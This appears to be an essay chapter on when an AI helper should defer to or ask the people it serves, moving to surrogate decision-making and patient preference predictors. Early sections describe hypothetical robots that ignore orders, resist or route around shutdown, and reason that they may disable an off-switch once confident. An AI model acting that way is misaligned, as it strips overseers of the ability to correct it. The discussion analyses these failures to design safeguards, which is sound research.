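So far the helper's probabilities have been correct. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated what happens when the helper's probabilities are wrong. A human repeatedly orders a robot to take one of ten actions. Each action has ten features, and the human cares about some features more than others. The robot uses the orders to estimate what the human cares about, but the human sometimes gives a bad order.

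With the right list of features, the robot eventually did better by following its own estimate than by obeying every order. As it learned, it became less obedient, until it followed only the orders that were best for the human, which is what we should want if its estimate is right. When the list left out features that mattered, the robot was less obedient than it should have been and could do worse than one that obeyed every order. When the list included irrelevant features, the robot was more obedient than it would have been with the right list, and it still eventually did better than one that obeyed every order.

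For example, suppose Fred is hard of hearing and likes a certain restaurant because it is quiet, though it is expensive, mediocre and far away. A helper who thinks he chooses restaurants by price, food and distance may conclude from his repeated requests that he is bad at choosing them, and start booking ones that seem better. A helper who allowed that Fred might care about noise would have taken his requests more seriously.

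Milli and colleagues suggest a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders or so unconditionally. For each order separately, it estimates the preferences that would best explain the order and checks whether someone with those preferences would have given it. If the list of features is right, the check should nearly always pass. If it often fails, the robot should keep obeying. In their simulations, this improved the results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't.

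Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes an error that uncertainty about the human's wishes doesn't help with. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 to the human or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and it knows that it doesn't know which. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has put a plus sign instead of a minus. If so, the robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever anyone tells it.

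The disaster happens in 5% of cases and lowers the average result by 2.5. Since the human can never gain more than 2, the average result is negative however well the human gives orders. Adding an option to shut down, worth 0, doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates no benefit from shutting down. If the robot is instead built to shut down whenever the human says so, whatever it calculates, the human can get an average of 0.9.

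Carey's faulty robot is completely unsure which of two things the human wants, so it isn't overconfident in the ordinary sense. It goes wrong because its uncertainty doesn't include the mistake it has actually made. Similarly, a helper might ask Fred whether he would like a jazz band or a string quartet at his party without considering that he might hate parties.

### When there is nothing left to learn

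Yudkowsky's research institute, MIRI, raised a related objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI supposedly built to satisfy human preferences. The AI announces that it will cover the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It isn't quite sure what that colour is, so it has some reason to ask people about the colour, but not about whether to make the paperclips.

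Yudkowsky argues that an agent that defers only to learn will stop deferring once it has learned all it can, and may stop sooner. A helper that expects to know Fred's wishes perfectly by next year has a reason not to let him switch it off this year, because next year it could do better for him than he could do for himself. Making the helper permanently unable to learn from Fred wouldn't solve the problem, because it would then have no reason to listen to him.

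Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge part of this, noting that a robot with another source of information may have reason to disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself. A detailed model of Fred's mind would be such a source.

None of this is a problem if the helper really does know what Fred wants, because on an account that values his answer only as evidence, asking would gain nothing. But a helper with a mistaken model can be equally confident. Suppose it puts the probability that Fred would enjoy a party at 0.999, when the evidence supports only 0.8, and that asking lowers the payoff by 0.1 points. The helper expects asking to gain only 0.03 points before that reduction, so it doesn't ask. At the correct probability of 0.8, asking first is worth 7.9 points, while holding the party without asking is worth 2. On this account, the duty to ask weakens as the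 helper becomes more confident, whether or not the confidence is justified, so the helpers who most need correcting may be the least likely to ask.

### Keeping a confident helper asking

One reply is that the helper should be calibrated, so that when it gives a probability of 98%, it is right about 98% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot in their model is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. A robot with too little uncertainty is hard to correct, and one with too much keeps waiting for instructions and gets less done.

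Calibration would prevent the mistake about the party, but it is hard to check at very high confidence. To be reasonably sure that fewer than one party in 1,000 goes wrong, we would need to see about 3,000 in a row go well. A helper can also be calibrated on average but badly wrong about unusual people or decisions. Buying Fred's groceries 3,000 times without a complaint is little evidence that it can predict whether he would want to sell his house.

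The helper could also doubt its own model. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.999, but the helper allows a 10% chance that the model is no better than a coin toss for Fred. The overall probability falls to about 0.95, and the expected gain from asking rises from 0.03 to about 1.5, which is enough to justify a slightly awkward conversation.

This works if the doubt covers the mistakes the model actually makes. Milli and colleagues' finding about extra features suggests that a helper can consider too many possibilities without much harm. But Carey's robot had plenty of doubt about the wrong thing. Neth adds that deferring to people was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly in advance. If deference depends on the robot starting with sensible beliefs about those preferences, designers have to get those beliefs right instead, which is presumably just as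 hard.

A better safeguard is a rule that the helper must ask, however certain it is. Before an operation, hospital staff ask patients to confirm their name and procedure even when nobody has any doubt, because operations on the wrong patient happen when everyone is sure they have the right one.

Such a rule can make sense even if every helper would calculate that asking isn't worthwhile. Suppose a company supplies ten helpers, all of which put the probability that their client would enjoy a party at 0.98. Nine are right, but the tenth has a faulty model, and the real probability for its client is 0.5. Asking subtracts one point. If none of them asks, the nine parties are worth 9.2 each on average and the tenth is worth −10, so the overall average is about 7.3. If they all ask and follow the answers, the nine get 8.8 each and the tenth gets 4, so the average is about 8.3. Each helper expects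 to lose 0.4 by asking, but the company knows that one of them is faulty and doesn't know which, so it should make them all ask.

The rule must require the helper to accept the answer as well as ask, or the faulty helper will ask and then hold the party anyway. The rule must also be hard to avoid. Carey shows that a robot built to obey shutdown orders may still take a route on which nobody can give one, if its faulty calculations favour that route. He recommends a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can check thoroughly and that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. The system must also have no incentive to remove or bypass the module, and he leaves open how to arrange that.

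Asking about everything would be a mistake too. People who have to approve fifty things a day soon approve them without reading, so their error rate goes up and their answers are worth less. It would be more sensible to require a question when an act is hard to undo or could do a lot of harm. (Anyone who thinks that answers also give permission has a separate reason for such a rule, which doesn't weaken as predictions improve.)

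### Whether language models ask

OpenAI already instructs its assistant, in published guidelines quoted in *SpecEval* (2025), to weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the burden of asking. Under these guidelines, the assistant should usually attempt the task and mention what further information would help, unless a mistake would be too serious or the request is too unclear.

Language models often guess even when they could have noticed that a question was ambiguous. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 general-knowledge questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. One was "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. They also asked the models separately whether each question was ambiguous. Most models recognised ambiguity fairly often, many of them in 60–80% of the ambiguous questions. But when the models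 were answering the questions, even those that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less.

The models tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were old by 2026. Many of them also called clear questions ambiguous, so the gap between what they recognised and what they did is smaller than it looks. Little is at stake in a question about Annie, and if a wrong guess wastes ten seconds of the user's time, guessing may be the right policy.

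More is at stake when an assistant spends a long time on a report. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied three research agents, which search for documents and write long answers with citations. One used GPT-5.4. The team first looked at how three junior researchers had reworded their requests after seeing an unsatisfactory answer. Their first requests had often left out the scope, the right technical terms, or the kind of answer they wanted. The team then removed the same kinds of information from requests in three existing test sets and scored the answers by how well they met the unaltered requests.

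Leaving out the scope or technical terms lowered scores substantially in most comparisons. Leaving out preferences about the answer usually mattered less. The agents' citations supported their claims about as well as before, so a user could receive a carefully sourced report on the wrong question. All three agents most often showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they noticed, they usually stated an assumption and carried on instead of asking. Stating an assumption didn't reliably help, and these answers often lost more quality than answers where the agent noticed nothing. That may be because agents noticed the gaps that were hardest to fill by guessing.

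The drop in scores gives a rough idea of how much a good answer from the user would have helped, because the original requests contained the missing information. The study doesn't directly measure what asking would have achieved, since nobody answered the agents' questions.

Some models ask much more often than others. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each worked through 100 sessions of office tasks with missing information and could ask a user questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Asking more often isn't necessarily better, since some missing information doesn't affect the result. In the block-building task in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), human builders seldom asked about ambiguous phrases, while a language model did ask what "the previous one" meant.

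*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests whether models ask for information when they need it. With all the necessary information, the models solved 86–91% of database tasks and 64–88% of software engineering tasks. When some information was missing and they had to decide when to ask a human for it, the best model solved only 38% of the database tasks and 12% of the software tasks. The software tasks may have been harder to solve with missing information because the models knew so much about ordinary programming. They filled the gaps with confident guesses based on how programmers usually do things, even when the task required something else.

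## Predicting the wishes of patients who cannot be asked

The models in those tests predicted the preferences of people who could have been asked. Doctors often have to treat patients who can't answer, so somebody must work out what the patient would have wanted. According to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, at least 70% of deaths in US intensive care units result from decisions to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, and only about 5% of patients can make these decisions themselves.

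In many Western countries, doctors and families apply three standards in order. If the patient left an advance directive, a document saying what treatment the patient would want, doctors and families should follow it. Otherwise a surrogate, usually a close relative, should decide as the patient would have decided, which is called substituted judgement. If nobody knows the patient's preferences well enough to do that, doctors and families should choose what is best for the patient.

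*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgement into a question and a moral claim. The question is what this patient would have decided in the present circumstances if they had been able to decide, and the claim is that the surrogate should act on the answer. A surrogate who does so is acting on a model of the patient, so substituted judgement is the closest existing practice to what Fred's helper wants to do. It is also a favourable case for the helper, because nobody can ask the patient and, as with Enoch's unconscious patients, there may be no present refusal to override.

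### How well relatives predict

Researchers usually test surrogates by describing a hypothetical illness to someone who is still competent, asking which treatments that person would want, and separately asking the surrogate to predict the answers. They do this because they can't compare a surrogate's decision with what an unconscious patient wants at the time.

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies of this kind, covering 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 pairs of answers. In one scenario, the patient has been in a coma for months after a stroke, can't breathe without a machine, and probably won't wake up. The question is whether doctors should try to revive the patient if their heart stops. Across all scenarios, surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly 68% of the time.

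Real surrogates may do worse, since they have to take in medical facts while grieving and short of sleep. But even the 68% is hard to interpret, because a raw score can look good simply when most people want the same thing. A study of stroke decisions, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, put four imaginary choices to 200 pairs. In the first, the patient could have either a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment:

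| | Patient would accept the drug | Patient would refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate predicted acceptance | 191 | 4 |
| Surrogate predicted refusal | 4 | 1 |

The surrogates were right about 192 of the 200 patients, or 96%. A statistic called kappa allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

1. 195 patients would accept the drug, and the surrogates predicted acceptance 195 times.
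2. If the surrogates had handed out those predictions at random, they would still have been right about 95.1% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²).
3. Kappa is the improvement on chance divided by the largest possible improvement, so here it is (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18.

Over the four choices, surrogates agreed with patients 76.5% of the time, but kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), never rose above 0.18. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would refuse the drug, and only two of the 19 who preferred a procedure to remove the clot over the drug. A stranger who always predicted the most common answer would have been right 97.5% of the time on the first question and 90.5% on the second, compared with 96% and 87% for the surrogates.

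The 2006 review found that surrogates were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had already discussed treatment with them. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a more recent review in which the median accuracy was 71%, includes some studies where surrogates did better after discussion. In a 1994 study by Sulmasy, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were 29% more accurate on average. Families who have these discussions may differ from other families in other ways, so this doesn't show that the discussions helped. A 1997 study by Matheis-Kraft provides more direct evidence, although it had only 60 pairs. Surrogates who listened to the patient discussing their values with a researcher made better predictions than surrogates who didn't.

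Advance directives have been disappointing too. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that relatively few people complete them, despite decades of effort to persuade them. It also cites a research summary by Morrison and others, which found no evidence that planning in advance makes people more likely to receive the care they wanted. Sometimes the problem is recording patients' wishes rather than predicting them. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* describes a study in which the orders in patients' medical records matched their expressed preferences only 30.2% of the time. A better model of those patients would have helped little, because they had already said what they wanted.

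Surrogates seem to mispredict patients' wishes partly because they assume patients share their own. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships to make end-of-life choices for themselves and to predict their partner's. Participants predicted that their partner would choose much as they themselves did.

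Many surrogates also aren't trying to predict what the patient would choose. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* mentions a study in which 78% of surrogates, mostly white, educated American women, gave more attention to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences. A daughter who keeps her father on a ventilator because she thinks it is best for him may know that he would have refused it. The same article cites a review in which family members predicted better when researchers specifically told them to use substituted judgement, so some of the errors in these studies may come from people judging what is best for the patient instead of predicting the patient's choice.

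Doctors can't learn much from a surrogate's confidence, either. In a study of African-American dialysis patients that the article also describes, patients and their surrogates agreed about the goals of end-of-life care in only 35% of pairs, and the surrogates' confidence had little relation to whether they agreed.

### Predicting from people like the patient

If surrogates often miss what is distinctive about a patient, a doctor might predict the patient's wishes just as well by asking what most people would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) tested this with a very crude rule. The rule predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that they don't want it otherwise.

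The team took this rule from opinion polls and used no other information about the patients. On the published scenarios it could handle, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates were right in 78.4%. The surrogates did better here than in the full review, probably because these scenarios were easier. Many of the scenarios described the patient's chances in words such as "unlikely", so the team used its judgment and counted gloomy descriptions as predictions of refusal and hopeful ones as predictions of acceptance.

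Two methods with the same overall score can treat individual patients very differently. In one of the polls, 75% of 1,311 adults said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule is right about all of them and wrong about everyone else, so it scores 75%. Suppose surrogates also score 75%, but are wrong about a quarter of each group. Someone who would want to be kept alive then has a three-in-four chance of getting their wish from a surrogate and no chance under the rule.

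A predictor that uses more information about the patient could be more accurate for such people. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed one in detail in 2014, called the Patient Preference Predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, they wanted to survey large numbers of people about their age, religion, education, health, values and experiences, and the treatment they would want in various scenarios. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what a particular patient would want.

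Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built the first working example with machine learning. They used answers from 1,811 people in the Swiss part of a large European survey on ageing, and tried to predict only whether each person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used the kind of information found in electronic health records, and a "personalized" model used more information about the person's preferences.

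The best result was 70.6%. To get this figure, the team split the data into five parts and tested a model on each part after training it on the other four. All three models predicted better than the respondents' partners did.

That comparison is fair because models and partners were predicting the same thing. The 70.6% figure is less informative by itself. Swissinfo's *Swiss overestimate survival chances after resuscitation* reports another Swiss survey, in which 80% of respondents wanted to be resuscitated. Always guessing yes would score 80% on a group like that. Starke's respondents were older and may have been more divided, but the stroke study shows that a method can beat people's relatives with little information about any particular person.

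### Whether statistics can respect a patient

In 2018, the philosophers Sharadin and John criticised predictors of this kind. In Earp and colleagues' summary, the complaint is that relying on even an accurate prediction fails to respect the patient as someone who used to make their own decisions, because the prediction is based on facts about a group rather than the patient's own values and reasons.

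Sharadin connects this with what lawyers call naked statistical evidence. Suppose a bus injures a pedestrian, nobody sees which company owns it, and one company owns 80% of the buses in town. That company is probably responsible, but most people would be uneasy if a court made it pay on this evidence alone. Similarly, a family might be uneasy if a doctor withheld antibiotics from their father because 90% of educated men his age would refuse them.

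Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler defended the predictor against these criticisms in 2022. One problem with the comparison is that the court can dismiss the case and leave things as they were, while the doctor must either give the father antibiotics or withhold them, and one of these is probably against his wishes. Earp and colleagues add that it helps to know whether a grandfather would want treatment in a coma, even if nobody knows why. Relatives often rely on generalisations too, such as "nobody would want to live like that".

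These replies work if nothing more specific is available. If the father once told his son that he would always want antibiotics, the doctor should listen to the son. Shalowitz and colleagues meant their method only for patients whose preferences are unknown.

The uneven distribution of mistakes seems to me a more serious worry than the kind of evidence a predictor uses. If a predictor reflects the majority's wishes, people from cultural or religious minorities will get the wrong treatment more often, and the errors will always lean towards what the majority wants. More data about those groups would reduce the problem for most of their members, but the mistakes would then fall on people who disagree with their own group.

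### A predictor trained on one person

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed to answer the critics by using the patient's own words. To build their predictor, the P4, they would fine-tune a large language model (train it further) on a smaller set of text, which could include the patient's emails, social media posts, health records and earlier treatment decisions, or answers to a questionnaire. Doctors and relatives could then ask the model about the treatment being considered.

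Nobody has yet tested one. In their 2026 paper, Earp and colleagues say they are working on a prototype, and their optimism rests partly on Starke's results and partly on studies of language models outside medicine. (One of them owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors, Inc.)

Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who later helped build the Swiss models, criticised the P4 in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* (2024). They doubted that it could grasp the reasoning behind a patient's preferences the way someone who had shared part of the patient's life might. They also pointed out that a fine-tuned model may reproduce the opinions most common in its original training data even if the patient held the opposite view, which would make it a population-based predictor that sounds like the patient.

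Earp and colleagues answer that developers can adjust how strongly a model reflects the patient's own data, and that only testing will show how well this works. They don't think the model has to understand the patient's reasons, but suggest it could still help people find them. For example, its output might include a 1990 email in which John was sad that a friend's father couldn't communicate after a stroke, and wrote that he would never want to be kept alive like that. Relatives could then decide how much weight to give such an old remark.

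The example is attractive, but what helps the relatives in it is the email. This is close to the main argument of Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*:

1. Either the patient's data contain evidence of their own values that bears on the decision, or they don't.
2. If they do, it would be better to read the evidence directly, and the P4 is unnecessary.
3. If they don't, the P4 has to fill the gap with patterns from the general population, and is unhelpful.

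She illustrates this with Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. Suppose that a month earlier Alice told a close friend that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and on a machine. A P4 might correctly predict that she would refuse life support, but her family would learn more from the conversation, including how recent and how serious it was. If Alice had never written about anything relevant, a P4 might still predict, in equally confident wording, that she wants to stay alive.

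Marchegiani thinks a third version is the most realistic. For most of her life, Alice belonged to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people, and she often said she agreed. Recently she told a friend that she was having doubts, but she kept repeating the old view to her family because she was afraid of their judgement. A P4 would probably follow the old view, because it appears most often in her messages.

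Her family would also report her old view in good faith, because it is the only one they have heard. The case is therefore a problem for substituted judgement in general, and it shows why searching a patient's messages might improve on asking the people close to them.

Marchegiani's alternative is a search tool, the Patient Preference Retriever. It would divide a patient's messages and documents into passages and convert each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. A language model would turn the doctor's question into two opposite statements, such as "I want to be kept alive with severe brain damage" and its denial. The tool would then find the passages closest in meaning to each statement and show them word for word, with dates and sources, for the family and doctors to weigh.

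This is easier to check than a P4, but it still requires interpretation. In Marchegiani's sample results, the tool lists Alice's registration as an organ donor as evidence that she might refuse life-sustaining treatment. But plenty of people who register as donors would like doctors to try everything else first. The tool would also show relatives exactly what Alice wrote, which could reveal her religious doubts or an affair. Marchegiani accepts that privacy is a bigger problem for her proposal than for the P4, and suggests that someone bound by confidentiality could review the results first.

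In her dilemma, Marchegiani also assumes that the evidence is easy to interpret. Suppose Alice never mentioned life support, but hundreds of messages show how she coped with a broken hip, what she thought of her mother's nursing home, and how much she hated needing help. No single message shows whether she would want life support, but a good model might combine them better than a family can, and the record of surrogates gives some reason to think that families do this badly. Marchegiani accepts that a P4 might be more accurate, but says it would have to be much more accurate to make up for being so hard to check. It would be useful to compare a P4 with a family that has been given the retrieved passages, which nobody has done.

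The methods so far stand as follows:

| Method | What it uses | What exists | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | Knowledge of the patient | Ordinary practice | 68% in the 2006 review |
| Rule from opinion polls (Shalowitz and colleagues) | The likely result of treatment | Tested on published scenarios | 78.5%, against 78.4% for surrogates |
| Rid and Wendler's predictor | Surveys of similar people | Proposal from 2014 | Not tested in full |
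| Swiss models (Starke and colleagues) | Survey data on 1,811 people | Built and tested for CPR only | Up to 70.6% |
| P4 (Earp and colleagues) | The patient's own writings and records | Proposal | Not tested |
| Retriever (Marchegiani) | The patient's own writings and records | Proposal | Not tested |

The percentages come from different questions, so they can't be used to rank the methods. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues, 2025) reports that no hospital had adopted any predictor in the 18 years since the idea first appeared. The paper attributes this to developers having modelled the predictors on advance directives, which give a few general preferences, while doctors in a neurological intensive care unit need help with particular decisions at particular times.

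### Which preference to predict

People's answers about CPR partly reflect what they think it achieves. In *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2024) studied 1,469 people aged 58 and over from the Swiss survey that Starke used. Those who overestimated the chance of surviving were more likely to want CPR. Hunziker, who led the survey that Swissinfo reports, thinks many people would probably refuse CPR if they knew how low the chance of survival was and how often survivors have brain damage.

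This is Fred's mistake about the boxes on a much larger scale. If Maria would tick "yes" to CPR because she has seen it work on television, training a predictor on more answers like hers would only make it reproduce her mistake more reliably. Under substituted judgement, the right choice is the one Maria would make in the actual circumstances, where a doctor would presumably have told her the odds. Researchers could avoid much of this problem by telling people the survival rates before asking them.

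Schwan asked whether a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) should predict what a patient would choose or what would fit the patient's values. Earp and colleagues prefer values and, like Enoch, would set aside an unconscious patient's morbid fear of needles. This makes the P4 harder to test, because they want to compare its predictions with what competent people say they would choose. That comparison would count the P4 as wrong whenever it correctly ignored such a fear.

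Waiting for real patients to recover isn't a clean test either. Some die, in some cases because the doctors followed the prediction. Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* describes an early project at the University of Washington whose researcher, Ahmad, can check his models only against patients who survive and can say whether the predictions were right. Those patients may have changed their minds. *Retrospective agreement and consent to neurocritical care is influenced by functional outcome* found that patients who had been through neurological intensive care mainly agreed with it afterwards if they had recovered well. If a woman would have refused treatment but received it anyway, recovered well and is now glad she was treated, she will say that a model that correctly predicted her refusal was wrong.

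### A prediction is not a decision

Marco Annoni objects that even a perfect prediction wouldn't preserve a patient's autonomy. According to Marchegiani, Annoni holds that autonomy involves taking part in the decision, and that the preferences that matter are those the patient expressed through "some specific act of self-determination". An advance directive is such an act, but a complaint about hospitals in an email to a cousin usually isn't, whether a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) is trained on it or a search tool quotes it.

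Earp and colleagues reply that a P4 draws on what patients said and did, which connects it to their authentic values. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a prediction based on Fred's emails still isn't his consent.

But the objection applies to relatives as well as software. When a son says what his father would have wanted, the father hasn't decided anything either. The son and the software can at best bring the treatment into line with the father's commitments, and if nobody can do more than that, it matters which of them does it more accurately.

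The exception is a surrogate whom the patient appointed. The 2006 review found that appointed surrogates predicted no better than other relatives, and cited this as a reason to doubt relying on them. But if a woman signed a form so that her sister would decide, the sister's authority comes from the form. The woman may have known that her sister would sometimes guess wrong and wanted her anyway. A patient could give a predictor the same kind of authority. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest that people could state in an advance directive whether they want a surrogate or a population-based predictor to decide their treatment.

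### What patients and families think of predictors

*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* cites earlier research that found strong support for such predictors among patients. It also reports interviews with 26 people from four US hospitals and medical centres who had experience as surrogates. Of these, 21 supported the idea, and the other five said they wouldn't use a predictor because they based decisions on the patient's best interests rather than the patient's preferences.

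Even the supporters tended to think that surrogates should decide how to use the prediction, whatever the patient would have preferred. Some worried that predictors would be biased against minorities, or that hospitals would use them to deny expensive care. The reasons people gave are more informative than the proportion in favour, because there were only 26 interviews and nobody had used the tool.

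If patients want a predictor so that they get the treatment they would have chosen, and surrogates want to be free to ignore it, their wishes conflict. On a strict reading of substituted judgement, the patients' wishes should prevail. But surrogates have to live with the result. Wendler and Rid reviewed 40 studies covering 2,854 surrogates, and HealthDay's *Proxy decision makers may have lasting emotional burden* reports that making these decisions often distressed people for months and sometimes for years. A prediction might relieve some of that distress, but it could also make things worse for a wife who disagrees with it and feels that she has to prove a computer wrong.

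Earp and colleagues describe a study by Benzinger and others in which German anaesthetists and internists were also generally hesitant about such predictions. They worried that they couldn't explain a prediction and that it would miss what was individual about the patient, though they thought it might save time and reduce bias.

### Patients who can still answer

Some of these findings also apply to people who can be asked. Surrogates in the stroke study had often known the patient for decades, yet they missed most of the unusual wishes. A friend who is sure what someone would say therefore has less reason for confidence than he probably thinks. Anyone testing a model of Fred should look especially at questions on which Fred differs from most people, since a model can do well on the others without any information about him.

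When a patient is unconscious, a model that predicts their wishes correctly 70% of the time may be at least as accurate as a relative, but when the patient is awake, the alternative is to ask them. A doctor who relied on the model instead would save a few minutes but get three answers in ten wrong, and would lack the patient's permission even when the model was right. A surrogate's authority to decide for an unconscious patient doesn't apply while that patient is awake and can be asked.

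Asking patients about their preferences can also help them become aware of those preferences, which a prediction can't do. *Assessing patient preferences for medical decision making* tried several methods of questioning people about their preferences and then asked what they thought of the methods. Of the 119 who answered, 85 agreed that the methods had helped them in this way. When asked about choosing a therapy, 121 of 123 thought it important to be able to express their preferences in detail.

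Ballantyne and Style suggest using a predictor while the patient can still correct it, an idea Earp and colleagues welcome. The P4 would fill in a draft advance directive, and the patient would change whatever was wrong and approve the rest. If Alice read in her draft that she would want life support because of her faith, she could cross it out without explaining herself to her family. The approved directive would be her own decision if she had read it. People often sign long documents without reading them, so a doctor should go through the important parts with her and ask whether they are right.

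## How well language models predict individual people

A draft directive saves Alice time only if most of it is right. Nobody has tested such a drafting tool on patients, but researchers have built models of thousands of people from their interviews and survey answers, and compared the models' answers with the people's own.

### Interviews with a thousand people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) describe the best-known attempt in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 US adults for about two hours, asking a fixed set of questions, including one about the person's life story, and improvising follow-ups. The participants then completed the General Social Survey (a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances), took a personality test, and played economic games for real money. To simulate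 each participant, the team gave a language model the interview transcript and told it to answer as that person. They left out 27 survey questions that nearly repeated an interview question, so that the model couldn't find the answers in the transcript.

Two weeks later, the participants did everything except the interview again. Their two sets of survey answers matched 79.5% of the time. This figure matters because nobody can fairly blame a model for missing answers that people don't repeat themselves. If Maria says she is "very happy" one week and "pretty happy" a fortnight later, no single prediction can match both. (She may not have a settled answer at all.)

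The first analysis used GPT-4o and produced a widely quoted figure of 85%. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains, this doesn't mean that the model gave the right answer 85% of the time. It means that the model's accuracy was 85% of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers. A revised version of the study gives raw percentages for a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5:

| Method | Survey answers matched |
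|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Always giving the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Model given demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Given the interview and the other survey answers, the model closed about two-thirds of the gap between always giving the most common answer and matching people's answers as well as people reproduced their own. But dividing accuracy by people's own consistency raises every method's score. On that scale, always giving the most common answer would score 75%.

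A model could in principle predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. Suppose Fred answers a question at random, saying yes four times out of five. Two of his answers will match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, but a model that always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time, without any deep insight into him.

An older statistical method scored 72.6% using demographic facts and people's other survey answers. It had to learn from other participants' answers to the very question it was predicting, which the language model didn't need. That is a considerable advantage when the question is new, but it doesn't suggest that the language model found something in Fred's answers that ordinary statistics would miss. (Three members of Park's team later cofounded a company that develops simulations of this kind.)

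### Why matching answers can mean so little

Suppose a researcher asks 100 people whether they would like a later closing time at their local library, and 80 say yes. Here are two ways of predicting their answers:

| Method | Right about the 80 who say yes | Right about the 20 who say no | Answers matched | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict yes for everyone | 80 | 0 | 80% | None |
| Predict no for 20 selected people | 70 | 10 | 80% | 0.38 |

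Like the opinion-poll rule for patients, predicting yes for everyone fails all the people who disagree with the majority. Selecting 20 people finds half of them and gets the same overall score. The correlation shows the difference. It is 1 if the predictions track the differences between people perfectly and 0 if they don't track them at all. (Strictly speaking, the first method has no correlation, because its predictions never vary.)

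It also matters how researchers calculate the correlation. They can check whether the model correctly ranks different people's answers to one question, or one person's answers to different questions. The second is much easier for the model. Nearly everyone agrees more strongly that they love their children than that they enjoy filling in tax forms, so a model can put one person's answers in roughly the right order using only how people answer on average. To find out whether it can tell one person from another, researchers have to compare different people's answers to the same question.

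### Digital twins

Researchers call a language model that imitates a particular person a "digital twin". Many researchers use a public dataset called Twin-2K-500. According to *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026), it contains 2,058 people's answers to 500 questions, 88 of which are set aside for testing. In the first test, the twins scored about 72%, which is 88% of people's own consistency when answering the same questions twice.

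Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave the twins a harder test. They went back to 1,784 of the same people with 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and sharing news, and measured 164 outcomes. They scored accuracy by how close each prediction came on the answer scale, so predicting 6 for someone who chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scored 0.833. They calculated the correlation across people for each outcome, then averaged the results:

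| What GPT-4.1 received about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Random answers scored 0.629, so most of the apparent success came from the scale and from what the model would have said about anybody. Hundreds of personal answers barely improved the accuracy of a model that already had the demographic facts. They raised the correlation, but only to 0.20, which is still low. If the answers and predictions followed bell curves, a twin with this correlation would put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

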